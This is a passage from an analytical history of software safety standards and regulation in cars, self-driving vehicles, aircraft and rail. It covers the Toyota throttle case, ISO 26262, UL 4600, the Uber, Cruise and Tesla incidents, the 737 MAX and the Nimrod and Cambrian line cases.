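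Carmakers buy most of their electronics, including the software, from suppliers, who keep their designs secret from competitors. A carmaker may therefore know little about what is inside a part. Carmakers already wrote long lists of tests into their contracts, and ISO 26262 gave them a common set of requirements for the development work too. D'Ambrosio notes that a carmaker can confirm its own compliance but must also obtain confirmation for the systems it buys. A supplier that refuses to provide it may lose the sale, even though no regulator is involved. Suppliers with several customers probably also prefer one standard to a different set of demands from each.

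Consultants, certifiers and toolmakers soon built businesses around ISO 26262. They made the standard easier to follow and had an interest in persuading more companies to follow it.

None of this shows how fully companies comply. The National Academies could not tell in 2012 whether every carmaker selling in the United States would follow the standard. Many companies had at least tried it on pilot projects, but they had trouble fitting the results into cars whose other systems had not been built to it. Companies also keep most of their assessments confidential. They probably apply the standard more rigorously to new, high-risk systems than to old code they carry from one model to the next.

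### The state of the art in a German court

German product liability law gives companies another reason to follow ISO 26262. Under the Product Liability Act, a manufacturer can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it was not careless. One defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science and technology when the manufacturer put the product on the market. An injured person can also sue under general tort law, where liability depends on whether the manufacturer took the precautions that were possible and reasonable at the time.

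In either kind of case, an expert witness can use ISO 26262 as evidence of what engineers knew. A company that ignored it would have to explain why its own method was as good, and would need records to prove it. Compliance is not a complete defence, because the legal test is the best available knowledge and a standard can fall behind it. Even if a company has never lost such a case, a lawyer's warning may persuade its managers to pay for the extra work.

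### Toyota's throttle

The best public evidence of how a carmaker wrote software before ISO 26262 comes from a dispute over Toyota's electronic throttle. In older cars, a cable connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle. Toyota replaced the cable with sensors that measured the pedal's position and a computer that controlled how far the throttle opened.

NHTSA received hundreds of complaints about Toyotas accelerating unexpectedly. It closed one investigation in 2006, citing "the need to best allocate limited administration resources", as Bagnara (2014) recounts in *On the Toyota UA Case and the Redefinition of Product Liability*. In August 2009 a Lexus reached more than 100 mph near San Diego and crashed, killing all four people inside. Investigators blamed the wrong type of floor mat, which had trapped the pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars over floor mats and sticking pedals,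 but many people suspected the electronics. NHTSA asked NASA to investigate.

NASA's engineers concentrated on the 2005 Camry, which had a consistently high rate of complaints. From April to August 2010, they worked in offices controlled by Toyota and examined more than 250,000 lines of code. Their main report was *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011).

The engineers identified two ways in which the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide. One was a software failure that the computer's monitoring chip did not detect. The other was a pair of faults in the pedal sensors that together looked like a genuine command. The engineers found a sensor fault in one pedal, where a tiny metal crystal had grown between two contacts, but a second fault would have had to occur in a very specific way to escape detection. If such pairs were causing accidents,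 single faults should have been much more common, and those would have left error codes and led to repairs. The engineers found no such pattern in the warranty records.

The leader of NASA's team, quoted in Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software*, said there was "no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, went further and announced that no electronic cause existed. NASA had not shown that, and acknowledged that no practical amount of testing could guarantee software free of faults.

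A National Research Council committee reviewed the episode in *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* and agreed that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation. But the committee found it "troubling" that NHTSA could not convincingly answer questions about the electronics without NASA's help, especially since electronic throttles were fairly simple compared with the systems carmakers were starting to introduce.

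### What 80,000 violations mean

Toyota had its own coding rules, which it said were older than MISRA C and covered about half of it. NASA checked the Camry's code against 35 MISRA rules and found that it broke 14 of them, 7,134 times in all. Michael Barr, a software expert who later testified against Toyota, checked the full set and counted more than 80,000 violations. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, also report that Toyota's rules included only 11 from MISRA C, and that the code broke five of those.

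About 99% of the violations NASA counted involved three rules on macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands into code. For example, programmers had cancelled the definition of an abbreviation 2,659 times, which can confuse people because the same name may mean different things in different places, but does not make a car accelerate. NASA's engineers reviewed warnings from several code-checking tools and found none that explained the complaints. One tool gave 1.41 warnings per thousand lines, and NASA considered a figure near or below one a sign of well-managed development.

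Koopman, who also testified against Toyota, defends the counts as a way to predict bugs. He cites a 2004 paper by Toyota engineers, which reported about one major bug for every 30 violations of coding rules. At that ratio, Barr's count would imply more than 2,600 major bugs in the Camry's throttle software. But the ratio came from Toyota's infotainment systems, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for different software and rules.

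The violations are better evidence about how Toyota worked. It had not followed MISRA C, and it did not always enforce its own rules. For instance, its programmers were supposed to specify what the software should do if none of the expected cases applied, but they left this out at least 105 times. No outside body had the job of checking before the car went on sale.

### The Bookout trial

In September 2007 a 2005 Camry driven by Jean Bookout crashed in Oklahoma. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, while the plaintiffs blamed the car's software. The case went to trial in October 2013.

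Barr and his colleagues had spent about 18 months with Toyota's code, much longer than NASA had. Their main finding concerned one of the program's 24 tasks, which Barr called Task X. It calculated how far to open the throttle and ran most of the fail-safes. If a memory error stopped Task X, the throttle could stay open and those fail-safes would stop too. A timer that should have restarted the computer could not detect that the task had stopped. In one test with the task stopped, a car whose cruise control was set to 68 mph accelerated past 90.

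Barr also concluded that NASA had relied on wrong information. NASA believed the main computer's memory could detect and correct errors, but on the 2005 Camry it could not. Toyota had said the program used 41% of a critical area of memory, while Barr calculated 94%. The monitoring chip contained software that NASA never examined and that Toyota had never received from its supplier. Toyota's contracts had evidently not given it enough access to check this chip, which was the cars' final safeguard.

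Koopman estimated how often a random hardware fault might matter. He assumed 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours for each chip, and that owners drove each of the roughly 430,000 Camrys built in a year for an hour a day:

430,000 × 365 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 31 dangerous faults a year

This is a rough estimate, and the fail-safes would catch some of the faults. But it shows why a design that lets one fault disable both the throttle control and its protection is a serious weakness in a large fleet, even if the fault is very rare in any one car.

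That weakness did not necessarily cause this crash. The monitoring chip would cut the engine's power if Task X stopped and the driver then pressed or fully released the brake. Barr's explanation therefore works only if Bookout already had her foot on the brake when the task stopped and never fully lifted it. He argued that many people who pump the brakes never fully lift their foot. The car left 150 feet of skid marks, which the plaintiffs took as a sign that she was braking against an open throttle. But Barr could not identify the specific defect with certainty, and a restart would have erased the evidence.

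The jury had to decide only what was more likely than not. It found Toyota liable, awarded $3 million, and decided that the company had acted with "reckless disregard" for others. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that the jurors had been ready to punish the company. Toyota then began settling hundreds of similar cases but still denied that its throttle system was defective.

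The trial showed carmakers that lawyers could use a coding standard against a company even though no US law required carmakers to follow it, although one verdict from a jury of non-specialists does not settle the technical dispute. Bagnara called the trial a turning point because lawyers now knew how to attack software in court. His company sells tools for checking code, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but a company deciding whether to pay for ISO 26262 compliance could hardly ignore the risk of a similar lawsuit.

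### What changed in US regulation

The largest penalty concerned floor mats and sticking pedals, not software. In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation into whether it had concealed problems with them, and it accepted an independent review of its safety processes. It had agreed in 2012 to a $1.6 billion settlement with owners over the lost value of their cars. It also updated the software in some models so that braking would override the accelerator.

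The National Research Council advised NHTSA to learn more about electronics and take part in writing industry standards. NHTSA responded with a research programme, which included Van Eikema Hommes's comparison of safety standards. The programme aimed to strengthen voluntary standards and to study whether minimum requirements for electronic controls were feasible.

But NHTSA did not make ISO 26262 or MISRA C compulsory after the episode, or start approving software before sale. The National Research Council pointed out that aviation rules also leave most design decisions to manufacturers, but that the FAA checks much more closely how they verify their designs. American carmakers continued to certify their own cars, and the strongest outside checks on their software still came after complaints, crashes or lawsuits.

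## Which safety standards have self-driving developers followed?

Self-driving developers have borrowed ideas from several safety standards, but no American regulator has made them follow one in full. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, including those that drive themselves. The companies changed their behaviour mainly under pressure from state permits, recalls and the courts. The industry resembles AI development more closely than aviation or rail does, because its cars rely on machine learning and well-funded newcomers have raced to deploy them.

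### Dangerous with nothing broken

ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to a later standard, ISO 21448, that ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, on the assumption that a car is safe if it works as designed. But a self-driving car has to interpret what its sensors detect, and it can get this wrong even when every part is working.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. The software detected both halves of the bus but tracked only the front one, and the car drove into the back.

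If nobody is at the wheel, engineers also can't lower a hazard's ISO 26262 grade by assuming that the driver would brake.

### Three standards to fill the gap

An ISO committee on vehicle electronics published a preliminary version of ISO 21448 in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Engineers who follow it look for gaps in the specification and limits in what the system can do, and then for the conditions that would make them dangerous. ISO gives the example of a car that assists with motorway driving and uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. Somebody may get hurt if one condition makes the car steer wrongly while another stops the camera from noticing that the driver is looking away.

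Engineers test the dangerous situations they know about and search for others through simulation and long road trials. They continue until the remaining risk meets a target, which they might derive from accident statistics. Road trials alone cannot prove that a car meets a demanding target. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven. With the same multiplier that applies to flight software, showing with 99% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse would take:

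80 million × 4.6 ≈ 370 million miles without a death

By September 2020 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, had driven 20 million miles in self-driving mode on public roads, only 74,000 of them without a human driver.

UL 4600 approaches the problem through a safety case, as defined in Britain's Def Stan 00-56. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, produced it with Edge Case Research, which Koopman co-founded. The standard lists many things developers might otherwise forget. Carmakers using ISO 26262 usually judge each hazard separately, but UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks. It also counts property damage as a loss.

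However, Koopman and Widen point out that the developer decides what "safe" means in its own safety case. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* notes that UL 4600 (2024) sets no pass or fail criteria, and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) adds that the standard gives no process for constructing the argument. Two companies could therefore follow UL 4600 while accepting quite different risks.

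Neither ISO standard fully covered machine learning. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that engineers often train a general model further for a particular task. This changes the model's internal numbers, so earlier evidence of its safety may no longer apply. The researchers also found that car standards covered data far less than general AI standards did.

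ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, is meant to help engineers make AI in road vehicles safe. According to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, experts from industry and universities in 17 countries developed it. Engineers who follow it must derive safety requirements for the AI, consider whether the training data are good and complete enough, design the car to limit the effects of the model's mistakes, and gather evidence for a safety argument. But it covers only the general principles of machine learning, not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

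### What the companies published

Waymo (2020) reviewed UL 4600 and other proposals in a paper on its safety methods and found none sufficient alone. It combined hazard analysis, tests of particular situations and large simulations, adapting established engineering methods to its own cars. A board of executives from its safety, engineering and product teams settled safety questions, and the company itself decided when a car was ready for a new place or type of service. In 2023, Waymo published its approach to building a safety case.

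Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published a safety case framework in 2021 that drew on UL 4600. It announced that it had completed its safety case before starting driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025. Tesla has published crash statistics for its driver-assistance systems, but these are not a safety case.

A published framework shows how a company reasons about safety, but companies keep private much of the evidence outsiders need to judge whether that reasoning is sound. UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment, but no federal rule requires a company to obtain one or show the result to a regulator.

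In public, Waymo and Cruise relied mainly on the claim that their cars would cause less harm overall than human drivers. Koopman and Widen object that a fair comparison is hard to find. An average can also hide a recurring problem. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, often by stopping in the way. Crash statistics may leave out such incidents, because a stopped car can block a fire engine without hitting anything.

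### Uber in Tempe

Uber showed how easily a developer could avoid a state's rules. In December 2016 it began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. When the state revoked the cars' registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona, which had much lighter rules.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

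Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. Uber's software also waited a second before responding to an emergency, in case it was a false alarm. It relied on the person behind the wheel to brake hard, but she was looking at her phone.

The board named her inattention as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The self-driving division had no safety manager or formal safety plan, and it had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. These failures had little to do with the difficulty of machine learning, and almost any of the standards in this history would have required a safety plan.

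Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing, and Uber stopped testing elsewhere for months. The company then reviewed its approach and wrote a new internal safety guideline, which *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes as a response to the accident. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora in December 2020. The board also recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, but NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary.

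### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, had a permit to carry passengers without a driver in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees met officials the next day and played them a video of the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part before the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had meant to rely on the video alone to disclose the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

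The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Within a few weeks, Cruise stopped all its driverless operations in the United States and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned.

Crash-reporting rules also gave federal regulators power over Cruise. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and Cruise's written reports had left out the dragging too. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and then paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. These were small sums for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Losing the permits did much more damage, because Cruise could no longer run its service in its main market. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need.

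The reporting order still mattered because it made omitting information an offence. It gives regulators evidence that they could not easily get from a company's published safety framework, though it does not require companies to follow any design standard.

### Tesla and the driver's responsibility

Tesla instead sold its Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems as driver assistance, which meant the driver had to supervise and remained responsible. Customers could therefore use them on California's roads without Tesla obtaining the driverless permits that Waymo and Cruise needed.

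After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit such systems to the roads they were designed for. The board could only recommend this change, as with automatic braking on trains. The other five carmakers replied, but years later the board was still waiting for a formal answer from Tesla.

NHTSA could go further, because it can require a recall. Tesla recalled cars whose software was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Another investigation began after Teslas collided with emergency vehicles. Koopman and Widen count at least 14 such crashes, with 15 injuries and one death. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and other controls meant to keep drivers attentive. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, partly because crashes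 had continued. In October 2025 it began investigating reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

Tesla can usually carry out these recalls with software updates, which are far cheaper than replacing parts. The updates can correct a specific behaviour quickly, but the lower cost also gives the company less financial reason to find such problems before release.

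Juries can impose a much larger cost. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver was to blame and had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and had oversold what it could do.

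In August 2025 a federal jury put a third of the blame on Tesla. The jury set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages:

33% × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. As in the Toyota throttle case, the jury was not deciding whether the company had followed a particular standard. But the verdict made it riskier for a company to rely on a driver's promise to pay attention when it knows that many drivers don't.

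### Britain and the United Nations add a gate

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024, requires the government to authorise a vehicle before anyone can legally use it as self-driving. The government must write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company is legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for its driving while the system is in control. Withholding safety information from the authorities, as Cruise did, can be a crime under the Act. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

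The United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, test its cars credibly, and give evidence that they pose no unreasonable risk. It must also monitor them in service and record safety data. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as central to the rules. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests if the case does not persuade them.

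The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Each member of the 1998 agreement decides how to put the rules into national law. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not adopt the text. China told the forum it was preparing more detailed national rules based on the draft.

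| Rules | Approval before use? | Benchmark | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 1958 agreement | Yes | A competent and careful human driver | Expected in force in January 2027 |
| Britain | Yes | Careful and competent human drivers | Full effect planned for late 2027 |
| United States, federal | No | None yet for automated driving | Standards still in preparation |

NHTSA planned to start by asking for comments on what an automated car should be able to do and how to test it. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wanted to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In a national strategy published in September 2026, the transportation secretary promised the first federal standards for "automated vehicle competency" and less red tape. The SELF DRIVE Act, a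 bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the states' differing rules with a clearer federal framework.

Meanwhile, regulators were still dealing with problems one at a time. Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended motorway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. In July 2026 Morrison was still asking companies to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews, years after San Francisco's firefighters had complained.

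### Would fixed standards have frozen the technology?

Developers and officials have long worried that detailed rules would lock in immature designs. Existing car standards partly support this worry. Many were written on the assumption that a human would drive, and NHTSA has had to propose removing the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that no human will ever drive. Morrison also wants to drop the requirement for mirrors in such cars. A rule written in 2016 about how a self-driving car should combine its sensors might have become just as outdated.

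A safety case avoids much of this problem, because the developer can change its design as long as it updates the argument and evidence. The UN rules follow this approach. For example, they require that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but set no numerical performance limits and require no particular technology. The car committees have also revised their standards much faster than the aviation committees have. By October 2025, ISO had marked ISO 21448 for revision, little more than three years after publishing it. By February 2026, it had done the same for ISO/PAS 8800, 14 months after publication.

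But flexibility makes compliance harder to judge. Morrison wants objective tests so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its car passes, and US federal law requires vehicle standards to be objective. Under the UN rules, a company instead has to persuade an authority that its risks are reasonable, so the authority needs people who can spot a weak argument.

The two approaches could be combined. A test of whether a car stops for a school bus leaves the company free to choose its sensors and software. Requiring Uber to have a safety manager and a formal safety plan before testing, or Cruise to give regulators a full account, would not have fixed either company's design. Worry about setting standards too early is a good reason to leave technical methods open, but it hardly justifies having no approval process.

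The UN rules will test how well safety cases work when approval depends on them. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, if one country's authority accepts a weak safety case, the same car could be allowed on the roads of many others.

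## Does following the standards make systems safer?

Following a software safety standard probably makes a system safer, but hardly anybody has tested this. The best-known figures come from a British study of one military transport aircraft, and an engineer who worked on it thinks people have misread them. Airliners have an excellent safety record, but their experienced makers and slowly changing designs may also explain it. It is much clearer how protection can fail even when developers do the required work. Often somebody has misjudged a danger before the detailed work begins.

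### The C-130J's software

Before Britain took delivery of the Lockheed C-130J in the late 1990s, the defence ministry ordered an outside assessment of the aircraft's safety-critical software (Granville and Harrison, 1998). The assessors used static analysis, which means examining a program's text and documents without running it. Daniels (2019), who led one of the Lloyd's Register teams, describes the work in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. He says Lloyd's Register analysed about half the software and another company, Aerosystems, analysed the other half. The Lloyd's Register teams covered only Level A and Level B programs, because analysing everything would have cost too much.

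QinetiQ, a British defence research company, published results in 2003. These are the anomalies per thousand lines of code, with averages for handwritten code and the best results for code that a tool had generated:

| Language | Handwritten | Generated by a tool |
|---|---|---|
| C | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Ada | 25 | 4.8 |
| SPARK | 4 | – |

Anomalies ranged from potentially catastrophic bugs to spelling mistakes in documents, and only about 1% had implications for safety. If that share was the same for every language, the average Ada program had one safety-related anomaly in every 4,000 lines.

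QinetiQ also reported no significant difference between Level A and Level B. This looked bad for DO-178B, because only Level A requires MC/DC testing. Martyn Thomas, co-founder of Praxis, cited the analysis as evidence that software can pass such tests and still have many defects.

Daniels replied that the figures could not show this. He said the schedule was so tight that his teams had to analyse the code before the developers had tested it, and most of it had not yet gone through DO-178B's checks. Thomas answered that if the data were that poor, the published article had certainly misled him.

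The worst program had one anomaly for every two lines of code. According to Daniels, a single contractor had written it in C for a supplier that had never developed safety-critical software. One of the FAA's designees rejected the program, and Lockheed bought a replacement from another company. The C-130J is therefore poor evidence of how many bugs DO-178B's tests remove, but in this case certification clearly kept very bad software off an aircraft.

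Daniels accepts the ranking of the languages, but only one program was in SPARK, and its developers had also specified it mathematically and used proof tools. Ellims (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, adds that the programmers may have been better.

### Why nobody has run the experiment

In 2014 two NASA researchers brought together academics, companies and regulators to discuss how to test the standards. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway argue that relying on an untested standard is an experiment, in which developers build the software and find out later whether it is safe. The experiment is unplanned because nobody systematically collects the data needed to show whether the standard works.

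People disagree about what it means for a standard to work. A standard might reduce uncertainty about whether software is safe, or prevent particular mistakes. It might teach developers good habits, or keep out companies that lack the skill to comply. It might also give assessors grounds to refuse a bad design, in which case even a badly written standard could work well if the assessor is good. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would keep building safe systems without any standards.

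It is difficult to compare accidents or defects in products built to different standards, because serious accidents are rare and companies keep their defect records private. Companies also count defects differently. One may record every bug, while another records only those found after the separate pieces of a program have been tested. A controlled experiment would avoid some of these problems, but it is hard to persuade professional engineers to give enough time, and students may not work the way professionals do.

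In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) proposed an experiment that might be manageable. One team would check an existing open-source program, such as OpenSSL, to Level D. Another would check the same program to Level C, then do the extra work for Level B and then Level A. Counting the defects found and the effort spent at each step would show what the extra objectives achieve, at least for one program. Daniels worries that companies looking for savings will otherwise drop an objective that matters, because nobody knows which ones do.

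### What the airliner record can show

By 2014 there were more than 22,000 certified jets in service, and no accident that destroyed an airliner carrying passengers had been blamed on a software failure. Daniels called this "a comforting and surprising result". Rushby had made much the same claim a few years earlier, and both wrote before the two 737 MAX crashes.

The claim leaves out military aircraft, injuries and near misses. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop counts 55 incidents involving software errors in aircraft and spacecraft between 1962 and 2023.

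It also leaves out crashes in which the software met its requirements. When Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed in Warsaw in 1993, in rain and a crosswind, the software did not at first detect that the aircraft was on the ground, so it delayed the reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the runway and burned, and two people died. Daniels classes this as software correctly implementing a requirement that was unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. Rushby attributes essentially all the known failures of flight software to flawed requirements and none to programming errors.

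This is fairly good evidence that DO-178 does its job, which is to make sure the code matches the requirements. Making sure the requirements are safe is mainly the job of other engineers, who follow a separate standard for the aircraft's systems.

Some failures are also missing from the accident statistics because pilots recovered from them. In 2005 a faulty flight-data unit disrupted the flight of a Boeing 777 near Perth, but the pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels suspects that aviation has depended less on its software than people suppose.

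Rushby tried to estimate what Level A achieves. The software involved in the known incidents had flown for far less than a billion hours, so he put its failure rate at perhaps one in ten million per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft very heavily. He thought this testing might be enough to show that even imperfect software fails less than once in a thousand times. Ignoring some complications about units, Littlewood's reasoning about imperfect software then puts the chance that a Level A program is imperfect at:

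10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

That is about one in 10,000, far from the one in a billion that people might infer from the accident record. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows how ordinary testing could account for much of the safety that people credit to the standard.

The record also can't separate the standard's effect from that of everything else airliner manufacturers do. Graydon and Holloway point out that developers might both follow a standard and build safe systems because they are careful. Practically every modern airliner's software follows DO-178, so there is no group of similar aircraft without it to compare. Some software has also made flying safer because of what it does. For example, terrain warnings have largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes once caused half of all aviation deaths.

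### The 737 MAX

The software that caused the 737 MAX crashes apparently did what Boeing had specified. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which changed how the plane handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

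On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots lost control and all 189 people aboard died. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a very similar way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The FAA asked a team from NASA, its own staff and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes an assumption behind the design. If MCAS activated by mistake, a pilot would take one second to notice and three more to respond. In that time the stabiliser would move only slightly:

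0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds ≈ 1.1 degrees

Boeing expected pilots to overcome that without difficulty. But the assumed response times came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do about it. The three-second figure dates to at least 1968, and the reviewers found no study that supported it. A NASA study had found that airline pilots responded much more slowly, even to events they expected. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and described the result as catastrophic.

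The assumption affected how Boeing rated the hazard. Boeing classed a false activation as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in more extreme manoeuvres, but not as "catastrophic". Aircraft regulations require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The FAA (2021) later put that reliance first in its list of safety issues.

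Even a hazardous failure must have a probability of no more than about one in ten million per hour. Boeing's analysis reached this figure partly by assuming that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range only one time in a thousand:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The system itself could therefore fail a thousand times more often than the target suggests. The reviewers objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant to help engineers choose flight tests and was not a standard way to show that a system was reliable enough.

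MCAS also changed during development. Boeing had designed it for high-speed turns, but flight tests showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A full movement now took about nine seconds, so a pilot who was slow to respond had to make a much larger correction. MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it. Boeing did not consistently update its hazard analyses to reflect these changes, and nobody identified how they might add to the crew's workload.

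The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing staff who acted on its behalf. Its office for overseeing Boeing had too few specialists, and some of them had little experience of important parts of the design. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but details reached separate groups in fragments. The reviewers believed that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have asked for a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots normally use to raise or lower the nose. The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing staff doing the FAA's work.

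Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of older 737s to need only computer-based training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Information about MCAS disappeared from the draft crew manual during certification, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully understand the system. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

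*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, also blames production pressure. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the aircraft complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft type could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The international reviewers were less sure that the aircraft had complied in every respect. Boeing had not, for example, assessed MCAS against the rule on equipment that pilots use.

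### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 XV230, an old British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed onto a very hot pipe. The defect had nothing to do with software, but the Nimrod's safety case was the kind of document that Britain's defence ministry later relied on for software too.

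The ministry had paid BAE Systems to prepare a safety case for the Nimrod, and BAE had finished its part two years before the crash. That work should have included looking for this kind of danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review, concluded in 2009 that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

He found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE presented its work as complete while about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. The engineers had considered that a fire could start near the hot pipe, but rated a fuel leak there as improbable, even though leaks were fairly common in the fleet.

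Independent assessment offers little protection if everyone involved already believes the system is safe. The ministry's project team was supposed to check BAE's work, and QinetiQ was supposed to give independent advice, but Haddon-Cave criticised both for accepting the safety case without examining it properly.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and more clearly focused on the main risks. The ministry set up a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010 so that the people responsible for keeping aircraft available and within budget would no longer be the main judges of whether they were safe.

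### The missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

On the Cambrian line in Wales, a signalling computer sends speed limits to a screen in the driver's cab, and the train brakes automatically if it goes too fast. Most of the track has no conventional signals or speed signs beside it, so drivers depend on the screen. On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran without any of the line's temporary speed limits. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h to give people enough time to cross. Nobody was hurt, and a driver noticed that a limit was missing and reported it.

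The signalling computer had restarted the night before and had not reloaded the temporary speed limits, but a screen in the control centre still showed them as loaded. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch reported in 2019 that the design needed an independent check of this data to reach the level of safety in the European standards. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had expected signallers to make this check by looking at the screen, which would not have revealed that the limits were missing.

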